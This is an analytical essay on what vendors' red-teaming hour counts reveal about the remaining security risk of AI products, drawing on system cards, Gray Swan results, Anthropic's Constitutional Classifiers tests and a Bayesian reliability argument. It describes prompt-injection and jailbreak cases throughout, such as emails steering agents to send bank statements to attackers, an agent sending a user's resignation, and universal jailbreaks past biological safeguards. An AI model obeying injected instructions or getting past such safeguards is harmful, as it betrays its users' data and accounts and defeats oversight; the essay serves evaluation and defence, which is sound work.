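# What red-teaming hours tell outsiders about the remaining security risk of an AI system

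## Red teaming and the figures that vendors publish

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before others do. Armed forces and computer-security firms did it long before AI companies. AI developers now red-team most major releases, using their own staff, hired specialists and, increasingly, other AI models. They often publish a number for the amount of work involved, and people deciding whether to buy, permit or insure the product must then judge what they can infer from it.

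A typical case is OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a page for the general public about attacks on AI products that browse the web and handle email. OpenAI reports that its red teaming has included "thousands of hours focused specifically on prompt injection" and that its teams fix problems as they discover them. The page gives no figures for how many attacks worked or how many still work. OpenAI also calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

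Suppose a company is about to let this product read its staff's email. The company now knows that people tried hard to break the product, but it needs to know how likely a break still is and how bad one would be. Like regulators, insurers and ordinary users, it has to judge this as an outsider, meaning anyone without access to the vendor's private test records.

### Agents, prompt injection and jailbreaks

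An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by opening web pages, sending mail, running code or paying for things. The model receives the user's request as text, just as it receives every email or web page the agent opens. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide an instruction in material the agent will read, hoping it will obey and act against its user. The AI researcher Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

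In a harmless example of prompt injection, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message is an ordinary newsletter, except for a line near the bottom asking any AI that reads it to finish with a recipe for carrot soup. If the summary ends with the recipe, the injection worked. The same failure matters much more when the agent has access to something valuable. In OpenAI's example, an email gets the agent to look for the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. Google lists documents and calendar invitations as other places that can contain such instructions.

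A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in a prompt injection. Testers have to look for the two in different ways, so hours spent on one are weak evidence about the other. The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most or all of the forbidden tasks in a domain such as biology.

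Safeguards are the protections around or inside a model. OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards against the use of its models for hacking: it trains the model to refuse, adds classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful use) and looks for abuse offline. A developer can change one layer without changing the others, so one model can be more than one product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Because the safeguards differ, a jailbreak rate for one product would be no guide to the rate for the other.

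Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Google calls its version a model card. These documents can be long (Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 is 212 pages), and few buyers will read one in full. That is part of the appeal of a single large number.

### Residual risk

Residual risk is the chance and the size of the harm that remain after testing and fixing. For one kind of attack over one period, a simple way to write it is

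$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times H$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks that reach the product, $p$ is the probability that an attack works, and $H$ is the average harm when one does.

Suppose a firm's email agent receives 1,000 injected messages in a year, and each one that works costs the firm $5,000. Both numbers are invented, but there are real test results for $p$. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injections hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra in an internal automated test. If those rates carried over to the firm's mail, which is far from certain, about 38 messages would succeed against Sol and about 2 against Astra. The expected loss would fall from roughly $190,000 to roughly $10,000.

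If the agent could pay invoices, $H$ might rise a hundredfold with $p$ unchanged. If the attacker were one patient person making adaptive attacks, revising each message in response to the defence it met, instead of a mass mailer, the old $p$ would no longer apply. Red-teaming hours are not a term in the formula. They can help someone estimate $p$, but only if that person also knows what the testers tried and what happened.

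Nobody can say whether a product is secure without specifying the attacker, the version and the period. Changing the attacker alone can greatly change the result. In a test of indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Variants of a model can also differ, even under one name. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release on November 17, 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant, with the system-level classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A tester who spent a week on "GPT-6.2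 Astra" that autumn could therefore have formed a poor or an excellent opinion of it, depending on the variant.

The testing period matters because tests from September may not cover the product that people are using in December. About eleven weeks separate the GPT-6 Astra card from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both newer models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and adds that this partly mitigated the problem.

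### Effort figures and outcome figures

Vendors and testers publish two kinds of figures. Effort figures measure how much people or machines attacked a system, in hours, testers, attempts or computing used. Outcome figures measure what the attacks achieved, such as the number of breaks found, the success rate or the cost of a break. Vendors often give one kind without the other. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions and tests models itself, publishes both in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Most of the examples below come from one tally of 26 models on that site.

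| Figure | Kind | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Effort | "Thousands of hours" on prompt injection (OpenAI) |
| Testers | Effort | 4,508 people (Gray Swan) |
| Attempts | Effort | 5.7 million messages (Gray Swan) |
| Breaks found | Outcome | 157,308 (Gray Swan) |
| Success rate | Outcome | 2.8% of attempts (Gray Swan) |
| Cost of a break | Outcome | About 36 messages per break, from the two counts above |

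The top half of the table shows that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, which is compatible with any number of breaks, including none. The bottom half shows that only 1,179 of those people, roughly a quarter, broke anything. The average of 36 messages per break combines strong and weak attackers with strong and weak models. A buyer would rather know how much money or how many working days it takes to break one particular product. Gray Swan has also paid out more than $1 million in prizes, but that total is another measure of effort unless it is divided by the number of breaks it paid for.

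The amount of red-teaming effort reveals little by itself, which is clearest when many models face the same event. In Gray Swan's challenge of November 16 to 27, 2026, which included 24 models, the share of attempts that worked ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Despite this nearly fortyfold difference, the makers of both models could truthfully advertise that their product had been through the same public competition. A large campaign also doesn't imply that any model withstood it. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier challenge by Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and broke every model.

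An attack success rate is easy to misread because it can be a share of attempts or a share of test scenarios. The share of scenarios is usually higher, because an attacker may get several tries at each one. GPT-6 Astra has figures of both kinds. In OpenAI's internal test, 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded. On a Gray Swan benchmark built from 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks as well as different counting methods, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

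The type of attack matters as much. OpenAI calls a prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override the instructions of the company running the product, and "indirect" when the attack comes from instructions in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. A firm worried about hostile email needs the indirect rate, which is about 75 times the direct rate.

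### What the large developers disclose

In early 2026, the figures that vendors published looked very different. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for the original GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 external testers. That averages about twelve hours each, though the average doesn't show who did the work or what they worked on. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published on February 5, 2026, gave success rates for prompt injection, broken down by the setting the agent worked in, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

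In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Those last figures are bad, but they are far more useful to a buyer than the 5,000 hours. Based on them, a company could allow the agent in its code repository but keep it away from the desktop. The zero holds only for the attacks in that test, but the buyer can at least see which uses need more scrutiny.

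OpenAI and Anthropic have each published both testing hours and figures on how often attacks succeeded. OpenAI added the GPT-5.6 injection rates to that model's card in August 2026, and its September card for GPT-6 Astra includes rates for repeated attempts from an outside benchmark. Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, includes an hour count for a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report weaknesses of a stated kind.

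In the system card for the same release, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. That is an outcome, but a ranking doesn't show how often the best model fails. The card for version 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

Google has disclosed less that an outsider can use. In a post on Gemini's security, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that an internal team "constantly attacks Gemini", but it didn't quantify that effort. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations, not red teaming, and Google gives them as percentage changes in performance, which are hard to interpret without a starting point. An improvement of ten percentage points could take a failure rate from 60% to 50%, or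 from 11% to 1%.

Outside testers fill part of this gap for the newer Gemini 4 models. Gray Swan puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds against Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4% and 2.9%. A buyer can compare these figures because Gray Swan ran the same benchmarks on both models.

Figures from the vendors' own cards are rarely so easy to compare. VentureBeat put several cards in one table, where a row of first-attempt attack success rates lists 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 5% for OpenAI's older o1. The GPT-5 figure came from outside testers before OpenAI had patched the model, and the o1 figure concerned malicious code. VentureBeat warns that the attack surfaces, attempt counts and criteria for success differ.

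Following a single vendor over time is not much easier. Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection with Opus 4.6 because it considers indirect injection the greater threat to businesses. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly solved them. Both decisions are sensible, but a customer who wants to know whether a product has become safer over several releases now has fewer measures that cover all of them.

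## What an hour of red teaming measures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly breaks down the company's count of more than 5,000 hours of red teaming. The 400 testers averaged 12.5 hours each, or about a day and a half of work. That is long enough to learn the interface, try the well-known attacks and follow up an idea or two. But the misuse that worries OpenAI most is biological harm, and the company expects that anyone using the model to cause it would have to keep probing for weeks or months, much longer than the average tester spent.

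The hours were split unevenly among the campaigns. Nineteen testers with biology PhDs worked about 380 hours, or 20 each. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, spent 80 hours in a single week. If the 5,000-hour total includes both campaigns, they make up about 9% of it. OpenAI also had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing test whether the model would help plan violent attacks, and two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection. The system card gives no hours for either of these campaigns, so a firm about to connect GPT-5 to its email can't tell whether prompt injection took up 50 hours or 2,000. It learns more from the fact that the two groups reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable.

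Even what the 5,000 hours covered is unclear. In the card, the total includes every campaign, including those on violence and prompt injection. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post about two government testing bodies, describes "5000+ hours" of testing the company's biological safeguards. These may be two different totals, or one description may be imprecise.

### What the count leaves out

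In a total of red-teaming hours, an expert's hour counts the same as a beginner's. In Gray Swan's public tally, about three-quarters of the participants never broke a model. A campaign staffed entirely by such people could run for 1,000 hours and find nothing, while a few of the others might break the model in an afternoon. Testers also have different kinds of skill. About half of the biologists who tested GPT-5 had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology.

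How testers are paid affects how they use their time. A contractor on an hourly rate earns the same for an unproductive hour as for a productive one. Someone competing for a prize has a reason to work longer on a promising idea, and perhaps to hide it from the other testers.

Access can matter more than either. A tester with only a chat window sees a refusal and has to guess what caused it. With API access, the tester can send attempts by script. If they also see a classifier's score after every attempt, they can tell whether a small change helped. Forty hours with those scores might achieve more than 400 without them.

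When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, its testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards and the system that bans abusive accounts. The testers found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. In its 80 hours with the programming interface, FAR.AI found no jailbreak that did this and still produced high-quality answers. Real attackers don't have UK AISI's advantages, so its success doesn't mean that an ordinary user could do the same, but a failure would have been unusually strong evidence that the safeguards worked.

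The product can change while people are testing it. This happened with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and can read a user's connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that part of SecureBio's assessment coincided with an apparent change in how the agent worked. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On some sets of questions it then scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. SecureBio was measuring biological knowledge, but a jailbreak test would have the same problem. If the product changed this way halfway through an 80-hour test, testers would have spent only 40 hours on each version.

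What an hour of red teaming measures also depends on the testers' goal and on what counts as success. The testers who worked on violent attacks compared GPT-5's answers with o3's, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-5's on safety grounds 65% of the time. Their work produced a comparison, not a count of breaks. The 19 biologists spent 380 hours looking for jailbreaks and reported 46 possible ones, or about one every 8 hours. OpenAI judged that only 3 of the 46 contained information of practical use for developing a weapon, or one every 127 hours. It added that another safeguard, a monitor on the model's output, would have blocked those three. The same hours therefore produced 46 breaks, 3 breaks or none, depending on the definition. A bug bounty can set a stricter standard. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions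 in a set.

Testers also need a rule for when to stop. One team may stop at its first success and another when the money runs out, and both can report 40 hours. A team can also give up too early. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT agent and found two new flaws. CAISI's experts at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had stopped a little sooner, it would have reported two apparently harmless bugs for nearly the same number of hours.

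Testers often repeat one another's work, so the total hours don't show how many different approaches they tried. Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts to get GPT-5 to help with biological weapons and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, which described six distinct kinds of jailbreak. The 19 biologists taking part shared a chat channel and built on each other's discoveries, which probably reduced repetition but may also have drawn them towards the same few ideas.

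An hour total also depends on how the vendor counts. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its "about 380 hours" came from timesheets, a contract for 20 hours per person or an organiser's guess. A vendor can also estimate hours from the number of attempts, as the section on Claude Fable 5 describes. Totals may or may not include time spent preparing and writing reports, and they don't always cover the same people. The GPT-5 total covers external testers, while OpenAI describes its "thousands of hours" on prompt injection as part of the work of internal and external teams.

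### The ChatGPT agent system card

The system card OpenAI published for ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025 gives no headline total of red-teaming hours. It describes each group of testers separately, often with the group's findings.

| Testers | Stated effort | Conditions | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 179 submissions; no hours | Pre-release web product with early safeguards | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold |
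| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Biological safeguards; access not described | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair; no hours | Began with o3 and older safeguards; could read the monitors' reasoning | Seven universal jailbreaks |
| Several cybersecurity organisations | No figures | Prompt injection | No count of breaks |

VentureBeat mixed up these figures when it wrote that 16 PhD security researchers had 40 hours to test the product and that the red team discovered seven universal exploits. According to the card, the 16 were biosafety specialists, FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing, and UK AISI found the seven attacks.

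The biosafety specialists considered only 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe. They sent in the other 69 for review, including 25 cases where they thought the model had been too cautious. The 16 submissions above the threshold are an upper limit on the number of breaks at that level, because OpenAI decided on review that some of that content was allowed. It dealt with the rest before release.

An outsider can learn quite a lot from this. People with biological training could sometimes get worrying material out of an early version. FAR.AI's attacks got through some layers of defence but not all, and it considered the product more resistant than others it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure. UK AISI, which had extra access, repeatedly broke early versions.

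The risk that remained after the repairs is harder to judge. OpenAI patched all seven universal jailbreaks, so they don't directly show how hard an eighth would be to find. GPT-5, whose card came out three weeks later, used the same models for its system-level protections, and UK AISI found another jailbreak in it that passed every layer. OpenAI answers that developing such an attack would set off many warnings and eventually get the account banned. It had tested this part of the defence by sending its own testers' traffic to its enforcement staff for two days, and the staff banned every active tester's account.

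OpenAI withheld details of the prompt injection attacks to avoid helping future attackers, but it published results from automated tests, some based on scenarios that red-teamers had found. Using its visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases. When an attack tried to make it fetch private data and send it away, it resisted in only 67% of cases, compared with 75% for a version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. These rates are for the model alone, without the product's other safeguards. Even so, a buyer with confidential files would learn more from the 67% figure than from any count of red-teaming hours.

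### How instructions steer the findings

Testers tend to look for what the organisers ask them to. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never defined a harmful response, while others had a definition for every category. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

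The researchers then tested the effect of the instructions' wording. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, and had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy. Each version described the harm at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. An attacking model, using the same method and settings throughout, wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran every attack against five models, for 22,500 attempts. They removed faulty responses, and another AI model judged the remaining 20,812.

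| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The last row does not show how the results differed between kinds of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. More specific instructions can focus an attacker, but they can also direct it to the best-defended topic.

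Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively, so the kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the model. This probably depends on the targets, which were five models with openly available weights. Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge covered a wider range of products and found a nearly fortyfold gap between the strongest and the weakest.

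The results also may not apply to human attackers, because the attackers were AI models and people may respond to instructions differently. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so their apparent effects may be due to something else in those texts. Together, the factors in the statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack worked. However, the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

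Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions the testers were given. That seems right for rates, and for reports that testers found nothing. It doesn't apply to an individual break, which is a real weakness whatever led the testers to look for it.

### When machines do the attacking

An hour of red teaming also means something different when software makes the attempts. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an AI agent that chooses, runs and scores attacks after a person has stated the goal in ordinary language. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes the agent. In their demonstration, the agent pursued 68 harmful goals against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours.

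That is roughly 2,600 trials an hour. At a hypothetical five minutes per trial, a person would need about 640 hours. A vendor could defensibly describe this test as three hours of red teaming or as the equivalent of 640. The operator worked for less than three hours, because they only described the goals and reviewed the results.

However fast the attacks run, the success rate depends on what counts as a success. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but they classify only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5%, as full jailbreaks. Another 20 were partial, and 253 ended in refusals. The 85% matches their total of 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. Since only 421 attacks got full or partial compliance, the 85% appears to include 152 refusals, which is also the number of findings they rate as low in severity.

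The same AI model planned the attacks and judged the results, and the paper has no comparison with expert human testers. The authors also acknowledge that they used a limited set of attacks and goals, so a complete assessment would take days. Even so, the demonstration makes it hard to treat an hour as a standard amount of testing.

A single campaign can also combine human and machine work. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, using more than 70 of its own experts and software that ran almost a million adversarial conversations. Neither the experts' hours nor the number of conversations alone would measure the whole effort, since the software made most of the attempts while the experts did most of the thinking.

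With trained attackers, much of the effort comes before the test begins. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated attacker that trained against a collection of defending models, with both sides improving. OpenAI reports that this used as much computing as some of its largest training runs of that kind, but gives no number. GPT‑Red also refined its attacks on a simulated version of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office before attacking the real one. It then achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. An outsider could learn almost nothing about this earlier work from the length of the final attack, and would learn more from the number of attempts, the computing used and the strength of the attacking model.

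### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, on October 21, 2025. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the company wrote that it had run "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming", and cited the ChatGPT agent system card. That card contains no such total. The only expert testing hours it gives are FAR.AI's 40, about 10 by two virologists from SecureBio, and three to five by each of seven biosecurity specialists. These add up to fewer than 100 hours, all on biology, and the seven specialists tested what a version without the usual refusals could do. OpenAI may well have done thousands of hours of testing, since the card also mentions prompt-injection testing without giving its length, but a reader can't confirm that from the card.

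OpenAI warned in its launch post that the safeguards would not stop every attack. Two days after the launch, Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that several social media users had already demonstrated successful prompt injections. In one demonstration, a web page could use the agent to set up a later visit to a phishing site. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company had done "extensive red-teaming" but prompt injection remained an unsolved problem.

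These were demonstrations, and Nolan doesn't report that anyone lost money or data. The red teaming may still have helped by removing many easier attacks before the launch. But after thousands of hours of testing, members of the public could find weaknesses within two days, which is a reason to doubt that a large number of hours means such weaknesses are rare or hard to find.

On December 22, OpenAI announced a security update for Atlas after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. In one example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the attacker found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had identified.

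OpenAI doesn't reveal the number or severity of the new strategies, or how long the human campaign had lasted. The automated attacker also had an advantage over the human testers, because it could try an attack on a simulated agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack before committing to it. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outside users. Some of the attacker's success may therefore have come from better access, and more hours might not have enabled the human testers to match it.

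OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than a year after its release. The hours spent red teaming Atlas are evidence about a later product only to the extent that the two share a model, safeguards and ways for an attacker to reach them.

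## Inferring the remaining risk from attacks that failed

When a long red-teaming campaign ends without a serious break, it is natural to infer that the product is hard to break. To get from "nobody broke it in $T$ hours" to a conclusion about a later customer's risk, though, one needs four premises:

- Later attackers resemble the testers in skill, access and persistence.
- The product hasn't changed since the test.
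- Breaks turn up at a steady rate, so an hour late in the campaign counts the same as an hour at the start.
- The testers reported every break they found, and the vendor counted it.

### If the premises hold

Suppose for now that all four are true. Breaks then occur at some average rate $\lambda$ per hour of attacking, and the chance that $T$ hours pass without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that still gives a clean result at least a 5% chance satisfies

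$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate at which testers find breaks. If they find none in 3,000 hours, the bound is one break per 1,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, and the test can't show how much lower. The table shows this for products of different strength. Its last column uses 3,700 hours, the length of a public test described below.

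| Average hours needed for a break | Chance that 3,000 hours find none | Chance of a break in the next 3,700 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less than one in a trillion | Practically certain |
| 500 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 37% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 4% |

As the top rows show, if motivated experts spend 3,000 hours attacking a product and find no weakness, it almost certainly has none that people like them would find in a few days. A buyer who mainly fears bored employees or casual troublemakers has good reason to be reassured. But the result does little to distinguish between the products in the last three rows, which carry very different risks.

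A buyer would also like a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived one for software in aircraft, nuclear plants and other places where a failure can kill. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior (a set of beliefs about the failure rate) and updates it on the evidence. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they gave every possible rate the same weight. After $T$ hours without a failure, the updated belief about the rate has density $Te^{-\lambda T}$, and the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

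$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,T e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

So a system that has withstood $T$ hours of attacks has only an even chance of withstanding $T$ more. This is weak assurance for a popular AI product, which can face far more hours of attacks after release than before. If 10,000 people each spent three hours trying to break a product that had withstood a 3,000-hour test, the formula would give it a 9% chance of surviving.

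Littlewood and Strigini call this prior "rather unrealistic" because it treats absurdly high failure rates as no less believable than low ones. A buyer may have good reasons to start with more confidence, such as the vendor's record with similar products. But then most of the buyer's final confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's worked examples, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and someone concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million. To reach that conclusion, the person must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

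### The two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen what users send to a model and what the model writes back. The company trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It then tested them in two public or semi-public campaigns within a few months, which gives outsiders a rare chance to compare a clean result with what happened next.

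*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier test, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The task was to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found one.

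The paper's summary gives the effort as over 3,000 hours, a cautious figure from the low end of a wide range. The researchers divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted a tester as active in any block with at least one query. They chose the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may overstate their own hours, which would make the whole range too high.

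On February 3, 2025, Anthropic announced the results and opened a week-long public demonstration. It later added the outcome to the announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal.

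| | Earlier test | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback to testers | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers had passed | Automated grader, usable again and again |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
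| Harmless traffic refused | Very high; about 44% of all traffic refused | Not published |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The figure of 339 may undercount the people who tried. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the figure seems to leave out anyone who didn't pass it.

With $T$ = 3,000 and $t$ = 3,700, the formula gives a 55% chance of at least one break during the demonstration. Using the mean estimate of 4,720 hours instead lowers that chance to 44%. One break is too little evidence to test a forecast this close to even odds. Still, the earlier result offered little assurance, since someone who knew only the number of hours had no grounds for expecting the system to last the week.

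The calculation also treats the prototype and the demonstration system as the same, although they were different systems. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. Anthropic then developed a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't state whether the demonstration used that version or how often the demonstration system refused harmless requests. If the demonstration system was much more permissive than the prototype, it may also have been easier to break.

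### Testing the premises

The testers differed from likely attackers in ways that could have made their attacks weaker or stronger. Anthropic used a Claude model to score applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted those with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to choose people who will be asking about weapons, but it screens out the people the safeguards are meant to stop. To win a prize, testers needed only half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, so they had no financial reason to look for a stronger attack. But they also had advantages that most attackers lack. Anthropic described the system's design to them and told them which answers had passed, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

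Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with ordinary software. A program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another because the two use it differently, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to estimate its reliability in one environment from a figure measured in another. For an AI product, the other environment is one where an attacker is trying to make it fail.

The assumption that the product hasn't changed is false for almost any AI product still on sale. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the testers' attacks against an improved version of the classifiers, fewer worked than against the prototype, but they caution that nobody had designed those attacks for the new version. A year later, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and thanked several outside groups for attacking "various versions"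 of it. Testing hours should be counted separately for each version, and the 3,000 hours were spent on the prototype.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how serious the new fault might be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired system for a long time. A vendor that adds up hours across a year of versions is overstating what it knows about the latest one, although setting $T$ back to zero after every small patch would be too strict, since most of the product is unchanged.

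Change can also help the defender. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the demonstration, so that people could look for weaknesses in a fixed target. In normal use, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness. In this respect, the demonstration was harder on the safeguards than real use would have been.

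Breaks didn't arrive at a steady rate either. If the four people who finished had been equally likely to do so on any of the seven days, the chance that all four would finish on the last two is $(2/7)^4$, or about 0.7%. The hours may not have been spread evenly, passing eight questions one after another takes time, and Anthropic offered no prize until the third day. Each of these could have made late finishes more likely. People also learn about a system as they attack it, so the 3,000th hour of a campaign can be more dangerous than the first, apart from any differences in how testers use their time.

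A vendor's count of breaks depends on what it counts as a break. The earlier test produced 113 reports, of which 85 remained after the organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. When an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give, four reports succeeded on the most resistant question and more than 30 on the easiest. Nine reports got substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, the best tester managed six questions across all their reports. The claim of "no universal jailbreak" was true because no single method worked on all ten questions, but testers had collectively got answers to every question at the half-detail standard. Some of these partial successes were weaker than they look, because testers had learned to score points from the automated grader with answers of little practical use.

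One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system, which kept sending text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a customer buys the whole product, and a leak in the deployment does the same harm as a classifier failure. With one break in the first 3,000 hours instead of none, Littlewood and Strigini's formula becomes $(T/(T+t))^2$, and the chance of a break during the demonstration rises from 55% to 80%.

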